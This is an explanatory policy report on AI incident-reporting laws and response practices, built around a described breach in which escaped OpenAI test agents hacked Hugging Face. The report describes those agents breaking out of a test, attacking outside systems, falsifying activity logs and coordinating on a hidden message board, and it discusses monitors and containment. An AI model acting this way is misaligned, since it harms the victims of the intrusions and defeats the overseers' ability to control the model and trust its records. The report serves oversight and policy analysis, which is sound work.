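According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can now demand information and, if the answers are inadequate, evaluate a model itself with access to its source code. A company that refuses a request or gives misleading answers can be fined for that alone, a lawyer told The Next Web. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These tools matter because required reports rely on the company's own account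 of what happened, and other people need a way to contradict it.

Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, which are products used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The deadline is 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

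The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes two main aims: to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns and to make providers accountable. For example, if software that ranks job applicants marks down certain names, it could breach rules that protect fundamental rights, so the provider would have to report it. Reporting would help applicants, who can't see the ranking, but only if monitoring under Article 72 reveals the pattern.

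The European Commission originally expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026. TechStory reported that in May 2026 EU negotiators reached a provisional deal that moved several deadlines for high-risk systems to late 2027 and 2028 but did not change the rules for general-purpose models. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so few providers, if any, probably have to file these reports yet.

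### What the American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as *SB 53*, was the first law of its kind in the United States. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The developer of such a model must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
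2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

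The first three require harm but the fourth doesn't, so California's law can cover events that the EU's definition doesn't. The difference may be small in practice, because few deceptions will clearly increase the risk of 50 deaths.

The reports can be brief. DWT (2025), a law firm, lists the required contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, but does not list the cause. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, though the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

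From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary of the incidents reported by developers and the public. Readers won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) points out. The summary therefore won't help a hospital choose between two models, though it could still help people who count incidents.

Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the law works. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

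New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but legislators later replaced it with California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 uses essentially the same definition. Both laws cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The shorter deadline would matter in a real catastrophe, but Fischer and Presta find that no escape by an AI agent has so far clearly met the definition, so it would not have sped up any reports of escapes.

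### US federal law and other countries

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. Other federal rules may still require disclosure. Listed companies must tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, and healthcare and finance companies must disclose some breaches of personal data. All 50 states also have breach-notification laws. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads customers about how safe its product is.

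Each of these laws protects investors, customers or the people whose data leaked, and an AI incident may affect none of them. When Anthropic's model sent 20 unwanted visa applications to the State Department, no personal data leaked and investors had little reason for concern. Criminal law doesn't easily cover such incidents either, because the main federal hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and it is hard to identify that person if an agent acted on its own.

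In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a disclosure process. That month NIST and two security agencies also published voluntary guidance that offers channels for reporting control incidents and near-misses. Members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. For now, a company that did not disclose an incident would defy the White House but would not clearly break a federal law.

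Elsewhere, mandatory reporting is rare. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require providers to stop illegal content when they discover it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Its network security rules, which took effect in November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a major incident and most others four hours, much shorter deadlines than those in Western AI laws. These rules should produce fast reports of hacking and banned speech, though they are less obviously suited to an agent that does something harmful but not illegal.

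South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. It sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents. India's cyber-security agency requires attacks on computer systems, including AI systems, to be reported within six hours, but this rule doesn't cover an AI system that causes trouble without being attacked.

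### How the laws applied to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. This incident is the best case for comparing these laws because it was serious, well documented and widely known.

At the hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

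That seems right based on the text. Nobody died or was injured, so most of the definition doesn't apply. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI couldn't rely heavily on the exception for tests, since it had designed this test to measure hacking, not deception. But a report would still require a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it would be hard to show that stealing test answers made 50 deaths more likely.

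Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the breach would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state's attorney general is investigating the breach, so OpenAI still faces legal scrutiny even though the breach fell below the reporting threshold.

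In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would improve the law, but it fits the kind of incident OpenAI had just had. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and probably the one at Australia's Medicare portal, where an agent retrieved non-public data. It would miss the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because anyone could submit those forms and no confidential information was at stake.

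**The EU.** OpenAI notified the AI Office about the breach. Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether it had to, and they dispute two points.

Whether the AI Act applies to internal tests is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a paper from the European policy think tank cep, notes that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, which would put the case outside the Act. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was already on sale in Europe, and argues that OpenAI therefore had reporting duties.

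Each side is partly right about what happened. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of the private data into a public dataset. The exclusion applies to models that are not yet on the market, so it seems unlikely to cover a model that customers were already using. OpenAI might reply that the version in the test had fewer safeguards and was in effect a different product. The exclusion also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials, and OpenAI had not intended its agents to reach the real world.

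The other dispute is whether the breach caused a kind of harm that the definition of a serious incident covers. Fischer and Presta write that it arguably didn't, since it caused no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious damage to property. The claim about fundamental rights is the most doubtful, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the private data included personal data, the breach might qualify. The Commission has also said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though its guidance isn't binding.

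*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) is more doubtful that the breach had to be reported. The case for a duty to report looks somewhat stronger, at least for the part involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which calls for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act's list of harms, and only the EU's courts can settle what that list covers.

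The uncertainty has practical effects. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the company also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board. OpenAI says the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit a security flaw there.

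If OpenAI is right about RubyGems, it probably did not have to report anything. But independent researchers had made the incident public, and the AI Office received no report from which to judge how serious it was. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly. The definition is so unclear that any company would be tempted to do so.

**The EU's investigation.** On 31 July, two days before the AI Office could enforce the rules, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk.

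In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has confirmed that the Office sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, but she did not name the recipients.

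A request for information isn't a finding that a company broke the law. The Office also doesn't have to prove that OpenAI owed it a notice, because Article 55 separately requires developers to assess risks and protect their models' security. But if the research exclusion in Article 2(8) applies, it would probably remove those duties too, which makes the dispute over it the more important of the two. If courts read the exclusion broadly, the Act would hardly apply to tests of unreleased models, and most known agent incidents happened in testing, training or internal use.

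**Other laws.** New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and would probably have led to the same answer as California's. OpenAI was not publicly listed, so it had no stock-market investors to inform. Data-protection law could apply whether or not the intruder was human (HSF Kramer, 2026), but the duty to report a breach falls mainly on the organisation responsible for the data, which in this case would have been the victim.

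### What GovAI would change

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief uses the Hugging Face case to argue that current laws don't cover important incidents and require too little follow-up on those they do cover. EU law, for example, doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another. The brief makes seven recommendations.

1. **Include near-misses.** If a network filter stops an agent from entering a payroll database, the attempt would become reportable. Regulators would learn about a weakness before anyone got hurt. They might also receive more reports than they could read, since a large developer's filters may block thousands of small violations a day. The rule would need a threshold for how close a near-miss came to causing serious harm.
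2. **Include training, evaluation and internal use.** On the evidence so far, this would make the biggest difference. It would remove the EU's uncertainty about internal tests and bring in the settings in which the Medicare breach, the visa applications and the police tip all arose. California would also have to lower its threshold for harm, because extending the present definition to tests would still leave out the Hugging Face breach.
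3. **Require independent investigations of serious cases.** OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the breach. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the agents had begun leaving each other messages in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An investigator with legal powers would not have to accept such terms.
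4. **Make it easier to trace an agent to its source.** Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police both depended on the developer to tell them whose agent was responsible. Better tracing would let victims report incidents that the developer had missed.
5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** Nobody can reconstruct an incident from records that no longer exist. This would be fairly simple for internal tests, but it would revive the dispute over storing customers' conversations if it extended to released models.
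6. **Try out safe harbours.** Regulators would offer legal protection for candid, early reports, at first as a pilot.
7. **Require plans to fix failures.** Somebody would check that the company had carried out its plan, and other developers would hear the lessons. Without this, a regulator could end up with an excellent archive of failures that keep happening.

The recommendations depend on one another. An independent investigator needs the stored data, for instance, and a report on a near-miss is of little use if nobody follows it up. The brief's summary doesn't estimate what the recommendations would cost. The second, fourth and fifth recommendations look worth adopting soon, because incidents in internal tests are few enough to investigate and involve little private customer data.

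### Should the law protect candid reports?

The sixth recommendation is the hardest to judge. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that the same details would be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove fault.

*OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a lawsuit that seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, but its published account of the breach may help the case against it.

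Simple arithmetic shows how this affects a company's incentives. Suppose an incident would cost a company an amount *L* in damages and fines if it became known, and that there is a probability *q* that it will become known even if the company says nothing. If it does, the company pays an extra penalty *F* for hiding it. A safe harbour removes a share *s* of the cost for companies that report. A company that cared only about money would report when

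(1 − *s*)*L* < *q*(*L* + *F*).

A developer might face $100 million in liability for an incident that has a 20% chance of coming out even if it isn't reported. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation added if it comes out, staying silent would cost the developer $20.2 million on average, while reporting without legal protection would cost $100 million. A safe harbour would have to remove about 80% of the liability to make reporting cheaper, and the victims would bear much of that reduction.

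A regulator could also raise the penalty for failing to report. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $30 billion in annual turnover would be $900 million. Staying silent would then cost the company $200 million on average, so it would report even without a safe harbour. Better tracing of agents has a similar effect because it raises *q*, the chance of discovery. If *q* were 60%, a penalty of $100 million would be enough to make the company report.

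Real companies also care about their reputations and what their staff think of them, and regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. But the calculation shows why vague thresholds are damaging. A company can't be punished for failing to report something it had no duty to report, so *F* was zero for the Hugging Face breach in California.

OpenAI disclosed that breach anyway, and Anthropic has published its own incidents without any promise of protection. Safe harbours may therefore not be needed to get companies to disclose incidents, but they might get companies to disclose more. OpenAI restricted its outside investigators on the questions that would matter most in court, such as how well its safeguards had worked. It may have done so on its lawyers' advice, though it could have had other reasons, such as security. If legal risk was the reason, a safe harbour might have led to answers that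 the public still doesn't have.

**Kinds of protection.** Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of protection as the same. California already keeps reports confidential but can share them with other authorities, so they could still help an investigator build a case. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is also fairly weak, because the facts in the report might still prove fault. A stronger rule would bar courts from using the report as evidence. Full immunity would go further and protect the company from liability for the incident itself.

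Immunity is hard to defend because a company could ignore a known danger, wait for the harm and then escape liability by reporting it. Barring only the use of the report as evidence is more reasonable, since plaintiffs could still prove their case with logs, emails and witnesses. That is harder in AI, where the developer often holds nearly all the evidence and a victim who has never seen the report may not know which logs to ask for, or even that an AI agent was involved. A safe harbour for reports should therefore come with a duty to tell victims the basic facts.

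The protection should also depend on the company's behaviour. It could cover only complete reports that arrive on time, and a company would lose it by lying, destroying records or knowingly letting a danger continue. These conditions could delay reports, because a company that isn't sure its report will qualify may consult its lawyers before it contacts the regulator.

Near-misses are the best place to start offering companies strong legal protection for reporting. Nobody has been hurt, so the protection deprives no victim of compensation, and near-misses are the easiest events for companies to hide. Where there are victims, confidentiality and lower fines for prompt reports, combined with a serious penalty for hiding the incident, would probably be enough.

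A pilot could also produce much-needed evidence. A regulator could audit a sample of internal records at companies with and without the protection, and compare how many serious events each group had failed to report. This would be a better test than counting reports, because the number could rise if companies sent in more trivial ones.

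## What happens once a harm is found?

When a company learns that its model is causing harm, its staff have to save the evidence, decide whether to stop the model, tell the people affected and later decide whether the model can run again. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary federal guidance that defines control incidents, divides this work into ten practices in five stages.

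| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly |

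The three agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say deployers may find them useful too. In its announcement, NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt them, because control incidents can happen at any stage, including deployment. The announcement also describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts", but the guidance doesn't require such impacts for something to count as a control incident. A company that relied on the announcement might ignore an agent that broke its limits without damaging anything outside the company.

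The practices are about agents that exceed their instructions, so they don't fit a chatbot that feeds a delusion or a criminal who uses a model to write malware. NIST plans separate guidance for such cases. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides of NIST's May workshop, gives as examples sycophancy that encourages self-harm and a foreign state that runs hacking operations through several accounts. The slides' working definition requires that the AI system caused harm, so it excludes near-misses, which the October guidance includes.

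The workshop followed from the 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the administration told NIST to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident-response teams. In November 2026, NIST said its next steps included updating its general guidelines for cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources for model developers. For now, a company whose chatbot harms someone has to adapt advice meant for AI agents that get out of control.

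### Deciding before the alarm

NIST, NSA and CISA want each company to prepare before anything goes wrong by writing down how it will respond to particular scenarios, defining what counts as an incident or a near-miss, scoring the severity of each and running drills. A policy might require software to pause any agent that contacts an unapproved server and an engineer to look at the agent within 15 minutes. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so two companies could still score the same event quite differently.

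They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the company. This is cheap, and it would probably help a lot, because Hugging Face noticed its intruder before OpenAI did.

OpenAI's experience before that breach suggests that clear thresholds matter as much as good alarms. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes a warning on 27 June, about two weeks before the break-in, when a team following up an automated security flag found activity linked to the test and to the agents' message board. More alarms might not have helped much, because the company already had several, including this one. It probably would have helped to have a rule that any sign of unauthorised communication between agents stops the test until someone explains it.

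Chris Painter, the president of the research organisation METR, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor and restrain the models they are testing, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone. People can also read a random sample of the data and plant fake violations to see how many the monitor catches. Without planted violations, a week without alerts could mean either that the agents broke no rules or that the monitor had stopped working.

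### Saving the evidence

Evidence about an AI incident is easily lost. In *Thought for the week*, an article for companies that use AI, Hengesbaugh (2026) lists what to save first: prompts, outputs, session context, the agent's memory and its tool-call history. Investigators need all of these to work out why an agent acted as it did. For example, the prompt may look harmless if the problem began with a note the agent wrote to itself a week earlier.

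Saving evidence can conflict with stopping the harm, because shutting an agent down may erase its working memory. When nothing urgent is happening, it is better to pause the agent and copy its state first. But if private data is leaving a hospital's network, an engineer should cut the connection, even if this means losing evidence.

The company should also keep the exact version of the model, with its settings and standing instructions. Developers update their products often, so an investigator who tries to reproduce a dangerous answer a month later may be testing a different model. Even with the right version, one attempt proves little, because a model that gives the dangerous answer in 2% of tries will usually give a safe one.

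### Who may stop a model

According to Johnson, the agencies encourage companies to write policies on when to take a model or a test offline. They also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to hear the risks before deciding.

That makes good sense for restarts, but requiring an executive's approval for every stop could waste the hours that matter most. A simple way to think about it is that stopping is worthwhile if

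*pH* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that continuing will cause serious harm, *H* is the cost of that harm and *C* is the cost of stopping. Suppose that pausing an internal test costs $50,000 and that a break-in at another company would cost $10 million. Stopping is then worthwhile at any probability above 0.5%, so a junior engineer with a mild suspicion should be free to do it. If shutting down a public service would cost its users $5 million, the same danger justifies a shutdown only above 50%.

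The second figure is based on a shutdown being the only option. For a public model, a developer can usually find a narrower measure that removes most of the danger and costs much less.

### Choosing a correction

| Correction | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025 | The earlier version has its own faults |
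| Narrow a feature | X stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes in January 2026 | Users look for ways around the limit |
| Ban accounts | Anthropic banned the accounts behind an espionage campaign in September 2025 | People can open new accounts |
| Limit access | OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group in 2026, at the US government's request | Honest users wait, and approved ones may still misuse it |
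| Suspend a model | OpenAI deactivated the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack | Everybody loses the model, including people who used it well |

Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, works best when an update caused the harm and the developer noticed quickly. It is less useful against a fault that every version shares. It also may not reach businesses that buy access to a model, because they can often keep using a specific version. Restoring the old model in a chatbot doesn't help a company whose software still uses the faulty one.

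Agents are harder to roll back because they carry information from one task to the next. Hengesbaugh summarises a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, in which recovery can include restoring an agent's earlier state, removing unsafe memories and retraining the model if the problem was in its training data. If an AI office assistant has saved a false note that a supplier changed its bank details, replacing the model won't remove the note, and the new version may pay the wrong account.

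People can come to depend on a model that its developer wants to remove. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the older model back for paying subscribers within days. Many of them were attached to the model's warmth, which was close to the sycophancy that had led OpenAI to roll back an update in April. A developer that withdraws a companion-like model for safety reasons should expect some users to be distressed, and should warn them in advance if the danger allows it.

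Deployers have fewer choices than developers. A clinic can stop using its transcription software, but it can't restore last month's version unless the supplier offers it. Hengesbaugh advises companies to write incident response into their contracts with AI suppliers, and to add AI to their existing emergency plans instead of creating separate ones. The contract probably matters more, since a clinic has little bargaining power during an incident.

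These corrections don't repair harm already done. If hiring software has been marking down applicants with certain names, fixing it helps future applicants, but somebody still has to find the people it wrongly rejected and reconsider them. That requires their old scores and CVs, which is another reason to save the evidence before changing the software.

### Who can force a correction

Developers made most of these corrections voluntarily, though sometimes under heavy pressure. But in the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act now lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, require the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

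The Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system from being made available on the market. Recall goes further and means getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. Withdrawal and recall have much the same effect for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch off access for everyone in the EU.

Before a recall, the AI Office can demand information and evaluate the model, then open what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer promises measures that deal with the risk, the Commission can make the promises binding and close the case. This process protects companies from hasty decisions, and EU courts can review the outcome. But it would be slow in an emergency, and a model that helped people attack hospitals could do a lot of damage while the dialogue continued.

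On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. They don't directly address whether a product is safe for Americans. But a company that serves the whole world through one system may find it hard to exclude every foreign user at short notice, so an export rule can have much the same effect as a ban. Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July.

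An executive order that month had called for voluntary early access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The description fits because the department could take models off the market and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June action shows that the US can stop a model without a law written for that purpose. But it is a poor way to handle routine safety work, because companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't judge whether officials applied it fairly.

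Other regulators have used powers they already had. Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models built from users' photographs without proper consent. Both actions rested on misuse of personal data, so either agency would have found it much harder to act against a model that gave dangerous medical advice but respected users' privacy.

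### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

All of these orders work only if somebody controls the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't shut off their copies and usually doesn't know who has one. If the developer publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the files and soon posted copies elsewhere, as 404 Media reported at the time. The researchers only had to finish a test, but they would have had the same problem if they had found a serious danger.

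A regulator can still order websites to remove an open model's files and cloud companies to stop running it. This would stop most casual use and probably most business use, but it would have little effect on a criminal with a private copy. It might also be unclear which files to remove, because people modify open models, compress them and merge them with others, and a filter that looks for the original files will miss the altered ones.

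Closed models have a weaker version of the same problem. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include someone who trains an uncensored model on the outputs of another company's model, a technique called distillation. If the original developer later suspends its model, the copy keeps running. Recall is still a much stronger safeguard for closed models than for open ones, where preventing harm depends mostly on the decision whether to publish.

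### When a model can run again

The seventh federal practice is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. This can go wrong, as it did when OpenAI restarted its tests in July, days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators whose work allowed the restart did not know about the agents' messages. An executive relying on their advice would have had no better information, so involving senior people helps only if somebody first collects what other teams have seen.

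The company also needs evidence that the repair worked. Suppose an agent broke its limits in one in 1,000 runs before the repair. Even if the repair did nothing, there would still be a 37% chance that the next 1,000 runs would all be clean. The company would need about 3,000 clean runs in a row to bring that chance down to 5%, and about 30,000 to show with the same confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000.

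These numbers hold only if the test runs resemble real ones and each run is independent. Neither was true at OpenAI, where agents in separate environments were helping one another. Clean results from 3,000 runs by isolated agents would be little evidence of what 1,000 connected agents might do together.

The company can also restart the model partially, by bringing it back for a few users or without the tool that caused the trouble, and restore the rest if no problems appear. This gives the monitors a chance to catch a failed repair while it can do only limited damage. Jackson and Ford wrote in August that OpenAI had quarantined the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it had not had even a partial restart. OpenAI also announced a brief pause in training.

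### Who investigates

The developer usually investigates its own incident because it has the records and understands the model, but it also has the most to lose from unfavorable findings. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that companies work with independent outside auditors and evaluators, and the Hugging Face breach was the first major test of this approach.

This led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR is a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do and how dangerous they might be. Two of its staff, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit.

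Jackson and Ford describe how little the three researchers had to work with:

- **Time.** They had six days for well over a thousand long transcripts and, by Jackson and Ford's account, more than a million message-board entries.
- **Data.** They got a much fuller set of records only near the end. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what the agents were trying to do then "shifted greatly".
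- **The model.** They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test their explanations by questioning it or repeating parts of the episode.
- **Tools.** They couldn't read everything, so they used OpenAI's Sol model for much of the analysis, although agents running Sol had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

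Besides setting the 18-day window and keeping its own safeguards out of the inquiry, OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

OpenAI deserves credit for letting the researchers in, since no law required it to. Without their investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's word for how the agents had cooperated. The investigation provides good evidence about the agents' behaviour within those 18 days, but almost none about whether OpenAI had been careless, which is what victims and regulators would most like to know. It is also a little worrying that one more batch of data changed the researchers' understanding so much at a late stage, because another batch might change it again.

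Johnson reports a different criticism, that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known non-profits such as METR and Redwood when they could hire established cybersecurity firms. A serious case needs expertise in both cybersecurity and AI behavior. Cybersecurity firms are better at tracing an intruder through a network and preserving evidence for a court, but they probably have less experience reading an agent's reasoning and judging whether it misunderstood its task or meant to evade a limit.

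Replacing one kind of investigator with another wouldn't solve the main problem. A famous security firm would face the same limits if it had six days, a restricted window and a client who could decline to hire it again. Cotra has argued that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. An outside body could choose the investigators and set their questions while the company paid, but that body would need legal powers to obtain the records.

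### Telling the people who were harmed

The last three federal practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Coordination helps victims stop the damage, notification lets officials warn others if necessary, and public information lets competitors check whether their own agents have done the same thing. Slides from the May NIST workshop describe the purpose of information sharing as collective learning and prevention, which is a reason to keep sharing after the company has filed its formal notice.

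Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article in TechRadar, complains that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". That is a slightly harsh description of the text, because the guidance puts affected parties first among the three reporting practices and asks developers to accept reports from them. But Parnes is right that developers hold the power, since the practices are voluntary and, like the AI reporting laws, give victims no right to be told about the harm.

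At a minimum, the developer should tell the victim when the agent got in, which accounts and files it touched, and whether it left behind any passwords, programs or copies of data, because the victim's own logs may show only an ordinary-looking login. The victim also needs a named person at the developer who can answer questions at night. The developer could send a first notice with the basic facts within a day or two and correct it later. Some notices would be false alarms, but a hospital would surely rather check its records for nothing than learn about a real intrusion three months later.

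### When to tell the police

Sometimes a user endangers people who have no connection with the company. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days and that an automated system had flagged the conversations. About a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders decided not to. The company's rule was to refer a user when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had not found credible or imminent planning. It contacted the police after the shooting.

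Detection worked in June 2025. The software flagged the account, people read the conversations, and the company applied its rule. The ban then made no one safer, and staff could no longer see what the user was doing. OpenAI later found that the attacker had opened a second account, which its checks for returning users had missed.

Later in February, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had changed its referral rules. A user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company can go to the police. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new rules. In April, Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

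These were changes to a company's policy. Canadian privacy law allowed a business to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatened someone's life, health or security, but it didn't require OpenAI to do so.

The old rule was meant to limit needless referrals to the police, though it looks indefensible after the shooting. Suppose that in one year a company's reviewers see 10,000 accounts with disturbing talk of violence, and that 10 of them belong to people who will attack someone. If the company refers all 10,000, the police will visit 999 harmless people for every dangerous one. Some will be novelists, and others will be distressed teenagers, whom armed officers at the door could frighten or even endanger. If the company refers only the 200 accounts that mention a target, a method and a time, it may catch 4 attackers and miss 6. OpenAI had argued that too many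 referrals could distress young people and their families. People who fear the police may also stop telling a chatbot about problems it could have helped with.

The numbers here are invented, but OpenAI could publish how many accounts it refers to the police each year and, where the police will say, how many of those referrals were useful. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether the new rule is too loose, too strict or about right.

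A company can also make better decisions if it has someone to ask. Police in British Columbia said officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. OpenAI's reviewers didn't know that, and the police didn't know about the conversations. A referral would have brought this information together, though nobody can say whether the police would have acted on it.

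## How did a company and a government agency build a safeguard together?

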